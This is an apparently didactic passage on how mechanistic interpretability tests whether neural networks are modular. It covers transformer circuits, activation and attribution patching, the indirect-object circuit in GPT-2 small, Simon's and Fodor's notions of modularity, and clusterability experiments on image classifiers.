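# Modularity claims about neural networks, and the held-out, preregistered replication that would test them

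## Circuits, features and how they are found

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which an automatic training process tunes until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the steps by which it gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Researchers split a trained network into parts, work out what each part does, and test the explanation by interfering with the parts. They sometimes report that a network is modular, meaning that it contains groups of parts that do separate jobs and could be altered separately. Much of the recent evidence for such claims comes from language models and depends on a few concepts and measurements developed around one architecture, the transformer.

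### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing of its own, and a layer can affect a later layer only by writing something into the stream that the later layer reads. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use, the stream holds 768 numbers at each token position.

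Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. At the word "it", for example, a head can give most of its weight to an earlier noun and copy part of the stream's content from that position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can switch one off and leave the others running. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a non-linear function, and the block adds the combined result back to the stream. A block usually has about four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the stream. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities.

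In circuit research, a "component" usually means one attention head or one whole MLP block. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 156 components. It has roughly 37,000 neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models of two to four billion parameters, which have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

### Features and superposition

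Few neurons in language models represent a single thing, which makes neurons an inconvenient unit of study. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that attention heads have the same problem, and conclude that a network does not divide naturally into its architectural components.

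Many researchers work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that stands for something. A feature for French text might be a particular pattern across several hundred neurons, and it is strongly active when the activations lie far along that direction. A single neuron is a special case, where the direction lines up with just that neuron.

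Directions can outnumber neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this. They trained a tiny network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

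Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference because the features' directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. The benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, so that few are active together, and when the network can tolerate or filter out the noise. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but it leaves open how much of the toy behaviour carries over to real networks.

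If features overlap in this way, reading them off takes an extra tool, and the usual one is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *f* of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, one direction for each entry in the list. In the standard version, training minimises

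‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, the first term measures how badly the rebuilding went, and the second, with a weight λ that the researcher picks, penalises the total activity in the list. The learned directions are candidate features. Nothing in the training forces them to mean anything to a person, so researchers inspect the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and sometimes alter it to see what the model does differently.

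Because of superposition, how much two abilities of a model share can depend heavily on the unit being counted, so a claim about their overlap is incomplete unless it names the unit. Suppose two abilities use entirely different features, but both sets of features are spread over the same 500 neurons in one MLP block. The abilities then share no features, but they share 500 neurons and one component, the MLP block. Switching off any one of those neurons would slightly damage both abilities.

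### A circuit, worked through on one sentence

One can draw a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are its components, neurons or features. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first feeds the second. Because everything passes through the residual stream, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small. A circuit is the small part of this graph responsible for one behaviour.

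The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences it averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name beat the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives only 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model on the task, probably because its score is stricter: beating one rival name is easier than beating the whole vocabulary.)

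Researchers use activation patching to find the components behind this. The procedure below follows Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, with the names in the same order as above.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, the sentence as it stands, and save all the activations.
2. Make a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", should turn negative.
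3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Let the later layers recompute from there.
4. Read off the new logit difference, and repeat for the next component.

Suppose the difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted value to −1. Patching that head alone restores two of the six points, or a third of the behaviour.

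Nanda applied this to the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching at the second mention of the subject flipped the answer; around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues had found the heads that move it, in those same layers. In their account, some heads first detect that "John" has occurred twice. The heads in layers 7 and 8, which they call S-inhibition heads, pass this on to the last token, where they steer a group of name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads.

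The result of a patch depends on the corrupted prompt. Both sentences above contain two names and have the same grammar, so patching between them cannot identify the parts of the model that recognise that a name should come next. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Each choice traces slightly different parts of the computation, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises trying several.

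The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean values into a corrupted run, as in the steps above, tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why these tests can give different results. If a later part needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works and corrupting A does no harm. GPT-2 small contains something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that had been mostly inactive took over the copying.

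### Attribution patching

Patching costs one run of the model for every component and every prompt, which becomes hopeless for single neurons or for large models. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Write *M* for the logit difference. Then, for each component,

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of *M*

where the gradient records how fast *M* changes as that component's activation changes, measured on the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. Two ordinary (forward) runs supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient at once. For GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda put the saving at about 30,000-fold if one wants a score for every head at every position.

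The formula assumes the model is linear near the corrupted run, so it is inaccurate where the model is nonlinear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. To leading order, the missing term is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. In their tests, correcting for the curvature of the component itself produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Nanda had already found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommended using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower methods.

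Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP can fail badly where the gradient is flat at the single point where it is measured. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs; they used five. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges or nodes and call the result the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit can change when one resamples or rephrases the prompts.

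### Testing a circuit and comparing two

Most tests of a finished circuit rely on ablation, overwriting the activity of chosen parts to see what stops working. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average over some set of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the value from another input, such as the corrupted prompt. Zero ablation is the simplest and crudest method. Later layers may depend on a part's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can cause damage that has little to do with the information it carried. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead.

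A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their 26, left the MLP blocks alone, and found that the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. Hanna and colleagues put scores from different tasks on one scale with the formula

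faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where *m* is the score of the circuit, *b* that of the whole model on clean prompts and *b′* that of the whole model on corrupted ones. With the invented values of +3 and −3 from before, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9. Their own IOI circuits show how much the search method matters: on the logit difference, those from real activation patching passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

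High faithfulness means that the circuit is sufficient for the task. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a circuit can score well even if the researcher has missed a spare copy of some mechanism in the model. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the effects. The effects were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

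To test whether a circuit is necessary, researchers ablate it and leave the rest of the model intact. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare this with ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating the random set, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model scores 90 per cent, and accuracy falls to 75 per cent after the random ablation and 30 per cent after the circuit ablation, necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5.

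Researchers compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. It is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a circuit of 10 heads and a circuit of 8 share 6 heads, they contain 12 different heads in total, so their index is 6/12, or 0.5. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits that share no parts score 0. Two circuits that each consist of a random tenth of a model's parts will have an index of about 0.05 by chance alone.

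The index does not show which parts the circuits share or how much those parts contribute, and it is the same in both directions even when the circuits differ greatly in size. For example, Hanna and colleagues found an index of 0.58 in nodes between their circuit for naming the country of a capital city and their circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" gems). The much larger category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

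## What it means to call a network modular

The capitals circuit and the category circuit in GPT-2 small share more than half of their nodes. A researcher could count this overlap against modularity, because the two circuits are not separate, or in favour of it, because the shared nodes look like a part that the model uses twice. Either would be a legitimate use of the word. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition across the fields that use it, which share only the idea that a modular thing divides into smaller things. They also list autonomy, functional specialisation, reusability, combinability and replaceability as properties that modules have in some fields.

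Someone who calls a trained network modular could mean any of four things.

1. The wiring falls into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. This is structural modularity, which researchers score from the weights with measures such as Q and n-cut.
2. Different groups matter for different tasks, whatever the wiring looks like. This is functional modularity, or separation.
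3. Several tasks use the same group as a subroutine. This is reuse.
4. A person can change a group, or understand it, without dealing with the rest of the network. This is independence.

A module in the full sense does one job, and researchers can alter it with little effect on other jobs. A job can be a single step that many tasks need, such as spotting a repeated name. Evidence about wiring alone doesn't establish that a network has such modules, and neither does the fact that a task splits neatly into steps. Sun and Guyon are right to distinguish the modularity of a task from the modularity of a model, because a network may reach the right answers without following the steps a person would choose.

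### Near-decomposability

The idea of groups with weak links between them is much older than the networks discussed here. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

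Simon generalized from cases like this that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. Once the cubicles in a room have reached about the same temperature, that one temperature is enough to determine the room's effect on the other rooms.

The heat flow can be described by a matrix whose entry *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The entry is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if they share a wall within one room, and small if the wall they share divides two rooms. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε.

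The analyst chooses ε, and the groups depend on that choice. In Simon's chemical example, setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides a substance into its molecules. This works well because the forces between molecules are much weaker than the bonds inside them. A trained network's weights may have no comparable gap, and without one, the number of modules partly reflects the choice of threshold.

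The propositions concern behaviour over time, and a transformer has no long run in that sense, since each pass goes through a fixed number of layers and stops. But the idea that groups exchange only summaries translates well. In the indirect-object circuit, the name-mover heads need a signal for which name to avoid. If the published account is right, they don't need the details of how earlier heads detected that the name had occurred twice. The walls are harder to translate. The architecture imposes almost none, since every component can write to every later one through the residual stream. Any walls have to come from training, and researchers can find them only by measuring how much the later parts use of what an earlier part writes.

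Simon also had an argument for why nature contains so many nearly decomposable systems. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and joins those in tens, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. In Simon's view, evolution favours things with stable intermediate forms for much the same reason. Training a neural network is different because all the parts are present from the start and each step can adjust all of them at once. Simon's argument therefore gives little reason to presume that a network is modular before anyone has examined it.

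### Fodor's criteria

In psychology, the standard account of modules comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Roughly, a modular system in his sense deals with a single subject matter, is innate, is not built out of more elementary processes, has its own localised neural machinery, and works autonomously, without sharing resources such as memory and attention with other systems. All of these properties admit of degrees, so by "modular" Fodor meant only modular "to some interesting extent", and he declined to define the term.

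Fodor thought informational encapsulation might be the most important property of a module. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use its current input and that database, but not everything else the mind knows. His main evidence was that visual illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. By 1985 Fodor treated encapsulation as essential and the other properties as a cluster that tends to come with it.

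The full cluster has nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) goes through one by one. The article *Modularity in cognition* objects to the common use of them as a diagnostic checklist, since Fodor presented them as neither necessary nor defining. That is a good reason not to score a language model out of nine, but several are still useful because they correspond to tests that people can run on a network.

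In a network, domain specificity concerns the range of inputs on which a group of parts matters. Fodor's "characteristic breakdown patterns" correspond to the effects of ablation. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal, and ablation experiments test for the same kind of selective loss. Localisation also carries over if it keeps the strong sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the circuitry is limited in extent *and* does nothing else. The indirect-object circuit is fairly limited in extent, with 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but a search on one task cannot establish whether those heads do anything else.

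A module in Fodor's sense is encapsulated, meaning that the architecture prevents it from accessing outside information, permanently or nearly so. Researchers can alter information elsewhere in a model by patching and see whether the output of a group of heads changes. But a transformer's architecture rules out very little, so a group that ignores some piece of information on the prompts tested may well use it on others.

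When people see one flash along with two beeps, they report two flashes, which suggests that vision uses information from hearing. A defender of modules can sometimes accommodate such a result by redrawing a module's boundary. For example, lip movements change which speech sounds people hear, and a defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that speech perception is a single encapsulated system that takes in both sight and sound. But if researchers can enlarge a module whenever they find a new influence on it, no experiment can count against the module, so they need to fix its boundary before the test.

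The remaining criteria are of little help in deciding whether a network is modular. A trained network's abilities come from training, so they are not innate, although one can ask whether runs from different random starts produce the same groups. A standard transformer trivially meets the criteria of speed and automatic operation, because every component computes at every token whether or not its output is useful. Whether something counts as assembled depends on whether the unit is a neuron or a whole layer. Fodor's modules are also closed to conscious inspection and have "shallow" outputs. Conscious inspection has no obvious counterpart in a network, and the Encyclopedia describes the exact meaning of "shallow" as unclear.

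Fodor's account also conflicts with how engineers commonly use the word "modular". He called modules vertical faculties and contrasted them with horizontal faculties, such as memory, that serve many subject matters. If a language model used the same subroutine for arithmetic, translation and gossip, a programmer would consider that a prime example of modular design. On Fodor's account, the subroutine would be more like a horizontal faculty, and relying on it would make those tasks less autonomous.

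### How the claims come apart

The structural claim can be true of a network while separation is false. For example, a network of 200 neurons could have two clusters, each densely wired inside, with hardly any connections between them. One cluster receives the left half of each photograph and the other receives the right half. The network combines evidence from both to name the animal in the picture and to classify the scene as indoors or not. Damage to either cluster harms both tasks about equally, so separation is false, at least for these two tasks. A task that concerned only the left half of the picture would need only one cluster, so whether separation holds always depends on which tasks are considered. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained small two-cluster networks and found that fairly strong grouping in the wiring is compatible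 with little or no specialisation.

A network can also have functionally separate parts that clustering by weight size misses. Suppose 100 neurons are all connected to each other by weights of about the same size, but the weights between neurons 1–50 and neurons 51–100 are negative, so whichever half becomes active silences the other. Arithmetic prompts activate one half and translation prompts activate the other. A clustering method that uses only the size of the weights puts all 100 neurons in one cluster, even though the two tasks share no neurons and deleting the arithmetic half leaves translation unchanged.

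The two halves of this network are separate but not independent. If someone retrains the arithmetic half and its neurons begin to fire a little on translation prompts too, they will start to suppress the translation half. People may want to edit a group of neurons as well as delete it, and an edit can disrupt a network that would still work after the deletion.

Independence can also hold without separation. Suppose ten tasks rely on one group that detects repeated names. Deleting the group breaks all ten. But if the later parts use only its main signal, "this name has occurred before", one could replace the group with a quite different mechanism that sends the same signal, and all ten tasks would still work. This is Simon's aggregate dependence again, and programmers want the same property in a library. Sun and Guyon describe work in image classification that comes close to this, in which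 researchers split a trained classifier into modules, one for each class, and recombined them into a new classifier without retraining.

Suppose that every task needs a core of 60 parts, plus five parts of its own. Deleting a task's five parts disables only that task, and deleting the core disables everything. The index for any two circuits is 60/70, or about 0.86. Simon met a similar pattern in economics. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods, which makes an economy nearly decomposable, except that consumption has strong links to almost every sector. He kept the concept and made a slight allowance for the exception. That seems fair when the exception is one subsystem among many, but in a network with ten such tasks the core would make up 60 of the 110 parts, so calling the network "modular with a shared core" would overstate how modular it is.

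### Opposite predictions about overlap

Separation predicts little overlap between the circuits for different tasks, while reuse predicts a lot, at least where the tasks have a step in common. So if researchers test whether a model is "modular" without saying which sense they mean, they can report success at an overlap index of 0.1, because each task has its own circuit, and also at 0.8, because the tasks share subroutines. Researchers who measure overlap between tasks therefore need to say beforehand which result they expect.

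They also need a baseline, because "low" and "high" depend on the size of the circuits. If two circuits each contain a random fraction *p* of a model's parts, their index will be about

*p* / (2 − *p*)

which is only 0.005 when each circuit is a hundredth of the model but 0.33 when each is half of it. An index of 0.3 would be striking for small circuits and unremarkable for large ones.

High overlap is weaker evidence for reuse than low overlap is for separation, because overlap is also high in an undifferentiated network, where every component matters for every task. Two tasks may also share a polysemantic head that does an unrelated job in each. To show reuse, one has to show that the shared group does the same job in both tasks. One way is to save the group's output during one task, patch it into a run of the other, and check that the answer changes as it should if the group does that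 job.

A more precise version of the reuse claim predicts how much the circuits for each pair of tasks overlap. Say a model has four subroutines of equal size. Task A uses subroutines 1 and 2, task B uses 2 and 3, and task C uses 3 and 4. The index is then 1/3 for A and B, 1/3 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. A researcher who predicted those three values from an analysis of the tasks, before finding the circuits, would have much better evidence of modularity than one who only found a moderate average.

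### One module, one model, all models

Claims that use "modular" in the same sense can still differ widely in scope. The narrowest is that one model contains one module. A single well-tested case is enough to establish this claim, which implies nothing about the model's other abilities.

A much larger claim is that most of what a model does is modular. Supporting it requires a sample of the model's abilities that researchers didn't choose for being easy to isolate. Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute. Fodor held that perception and language are modular but that reasoning and belief formation are not. Later writers such as Sperber and Carruthers argued that those are modular too, a view called massive modularity, but they used a less demanding definition of a module. The definition could easily loosen in the same way for language models. If "modular" means strict separation when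 researchers study copying a name, but only "some heads matter more than others" when they study reasoning, then the wider claim isn't a generalisation of the narrow one.

A claim about language models in general also needs to be tested on a sample of models with different architectures, sizes and training data. Testing more prompts on GPT-2 small does not show whether the claim holds for other models.

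Simon wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our observation, and Fodor thought that modular systems might be the only cognitive systems we have a serious hope of understanding. If they are right, a list of successful circuit analyses will over-represent the modular parts of a network. A researcher who wants to estimate how much of a network is modular has to count the failed analyses too.

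For one model and a stated list of tasks, the four claims make these predictions:

| Claim | What it predicts | Overlap between tasks | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity | The units divide into groups with weaker links between them than in shuffled versions of the same network | No prediction | Shuffled versions divide just as cleanly |
| Functional modularity (separation) | Ablating one task's group harms that task far more than the others | Low for circuits of that size | Ablating the group harms other tasks about as much as its own |
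| Reuse | Tasks with a common step share the parts that carry it out, and those parts do the same job in each task | High where tasks have a step in common, low elsewhere | Tasks with a common step share no more parts than other tasks do, or the shared parts do different jobs |
| Independence | One can rework the inside of a group, keeping its main signal, without disturbing anything else | No prediction | Such changes break unrelated behaviour, or explaining the group requires details from all over the network |

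## Modules found by grouping weights, neurons and features

Structural modularity is the easiest of the four claims to test because it requires only the weights. Researchers usually turn the network into a graph, search for the division into groups with the best score, and compare that score with those of similar graphs that lack modular structure. Studies of neural networks have mostly borrowed two scores, one from research on networks such as friendships and food webs, and the other from computer vision, where it was used to divide images into regions.

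### Two scores, computed by hand

In one six-node graph, A, B and C all link to one another, as do D, E and F, and a seventh edge joins C to D. The graph divides naturally into two triangles.

Modularity, written Q, compares the edges inside groups with the number that chance would put there. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, defines chance by imagining that the edges fall at random while each node keeps its degree, the number of edges it has. Two nodes with degrees *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, in a graph with *m* edges, then share *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* edges on average. C and D have three edges each, so their expected number is 9/14, or 0.64. Adding up over all pairs within each group gives a formula that is easier to use:

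Q = Σ [ *l*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over the groups, *l* is the number of edges inside a group, and *d* is the total degree of its nodes. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and Q is 0.357. A bad division, with A, C and E in one group and B, D and F in the other, has only one edge inside each group and scores −0.214. With *g* groups, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0.5 for two groups.

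The normalised cut, or n-cut, looks at the edges that leave each group:

n-cut = Σ (edge weight leaving the group / total degree of the group)

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. One edge leaves each triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, while the bad division has an n-cut of 1.43. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary, which is easier to interpret. For the triangles, that share is one seventh.

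### Why a high score proves little

In a random graph, every pair of nodes has the same probability *p* of being linked, so any groups in it are accidents. One might expect such a graph to score about zero. In 2004, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that it can score very well. For a random graph of *S* nodes they give the approximation

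Q ≈ (1 − 2/√*S*) · (2/*pS*)^(2/3)

With 200 nodes and *p* = 0.02, or about four links per node, this comes to 0.54. That is higher than the score for the two triangles, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the number of groups differs.

Newman's formula subtracts the share of links expected to fall inside groups by chance, but that expectation assumes the division was fixed in advance. Researchers instead report the best division they can find, and 200 nodes can be divided in an enormous number of ways. In the example above, a random division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group, while a search typically finds a division with about 36 in each.

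Regular graphs can have an even higher Q. Another formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives a Q of 0.86 for a ring of 200 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, even though no place on the ring differs from any other. A simple layered neural network similarly links each layer only to the next, so cutting it between layers will give fairly clean groups regardless of training.

A score therefore needs a null model, and ideally some outside evidence that the groups matter. Newman's example of such evidence comes from a karate club, where the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had mapped the members' friendships in the 1970s. The club later split in two after a dispute, and the algorithm's division of the friendship graph matched the real split exactly. Neural networks have no comparable split to check against, so researchers have to test the groups in other ways.

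### Shuffling the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured the n-cut of image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths, so the graph did not distinguish excitation from inhibition. They used spectral clustering to divide it into 12 clusters. For the null model, they made 50 copies of each network and shuffled the weights within each layer. The copies kept the layers and the weight values in each layer, but not the arrangement of those weights. The researchers then tested whether the original network had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies.

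Their basic network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. After training, they pruned away 90 per cent of the weights. Five networks trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. Five trained with dropout averaged 8.35, compared with 9.25. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles.

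That is good evidence of structure, but the structure is rather weak, and the clusters are much less separate than the rooms in Simon's example. On average, about 70 per cent of a cluster's edge weight leads out of the cluster (8.35 divided by 12), compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled networks.

The finding also varies with the type of network and training. No small convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, was more clusterable than all its shuffles when trained on digits plainly or with dropout. Basic networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, were far less clusterable than their shuffles after pruning, with an n-cut of 10.06 against an average of 2.72. Six large classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection all had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. But for one of them, ResNet-34, the n-cut was 6.318 against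 6.375 for its shuffles. This gap is less than 1 per cent, although it is dozens of standard deviations wide because the shuffles varied so little.

The researchers' choices also affected the results. In a check on pruned networks with 320 shuffles each, 116 of 120 comparisons favoured the trained network when there were 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none of 40 did when there were two. Training with an L2 penalty (another way to keep weights small) occasionally gave an n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues attributed this to tiny disconnected groups and retrained until the value was clearly higher. Their reason is sensible, but retraining means the reported L2 networks were selected by their n-cut.

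One of their experiments suggests that the clusters needn't correspond to subtasks. Ten networks without dropout memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, a task with no natural subtasks. All ten were more clusterable than every shuffle (8.75 against 9.15, where lower means more clusterable). Networks that failed to learn a larger set of noise images showed no such effect, so learning seems to produce the structure even when the data have no meaningful pattern.

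The task makes some difference to how clusterable a network is. In one experiment, each image held two shrunken digits side by side. When the label was the last digit of their sum, processing the halves separately could help, and the pruned networks' n-cut was 0.72 below that of their shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the label was that digit, the gap was 0.11. But networks that learned both digits and pictures of vertical lines were less clusterable than networks that learned only the lines, whereas one would expect the opposite if each kind of picture got its own region. Together, these experiments support structural modularity, in the sense of more grouping than the weights would have by chance, but not separation, reuse or independence.

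### How much grouping in the wiring is enough?

Béna and Goodman could study this directly because they set the wiring themselves. They built two recurrent subnetworks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different digit. The whole network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The subnetworks therefore needed to exchange only a single bit, whether their own digit was odd or even. The experimenters varied *p*, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections from each subnetwork to the other that were present, which fixes Q:

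Q = ½ · (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained a small readout from each subnetwork to see which digit it could identify. Second, they learned which weights were needed for each digit and counted how many were in that digit's own subnetwork. Third, they checked how much a subnetwork's activity changed when only the other digit changed. The first and third measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 connections remained in each direction. The second measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation.

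The comparison case is a fully connected network with a Q of zero. Because the experimenters changed the wiring and the function changed with it, the result supports a causal link from structural modularity to functional separation, but only at extreme levels of modularity. It comes from one task, with wiring limits set before training. A network that developed its own groups might match them to subtasks better. Even so, Filan and colleagues' networks are far from that extreme. If their 12 clusters were equal in size, an n-cut of 8.35 would correspond to a Q of about 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.92.

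### What the clusters do

Some of the same researchers later tested the clusters' function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided similar clusters by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unlike shuffling, this null model takes the trained network as given and tests whether these particular groups of neurons are unusual within it.

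They first deleted each group and recorded the loss of accuracy. The clustering picked out an unusual number of groups whose deletion was very damaging, but deleting an average group was not consistently more damaging than deleting a random one. In VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, it did about one and a half times as much damage. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it did only about half as much damage as deleting a random group when the clusters came from the weights of the whole network.

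Next they tested whether groups specialise in particular classes. If a group mainly recognises cats, deleting it should impair recognition of cats much more than of lorries. In every network they tested this way, and with every clustering method, the damage from deleting a group was on average spread more evenly across classes than the damage from deleting a random group.

They had more success with artificial images built to excite a whole group at once. A single image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's neurons detect related things. But half of the clusterings grouped neurons by how correlated their activity was, and correlated neurons would probably respond to the same image anyway. In the CIFAR-10 network, those clusters were about twice as excitable as random groups, whereas clusters based on weights were slightly more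 excitable than random groups in one version and less excitable in the other.

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth a closer look, and that seems the right use for it. It provides only weak evidence for separation, because a group can be important to the whole task without being selective, and the results on the measure closest to selectivity counted against separation.

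### Similar inputs or similar effects

Researchers can also group neurons by behavior instead of by weights, but neurons can be alike in what they respond to without being alike in how they affect the output, or the reverse. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, two neurons might both respond to a loop, but one raises the score for 8 and the other lowers the score for 1. Another two might both raise the score for 9, although one responds to a straight tail and the other to a loop.

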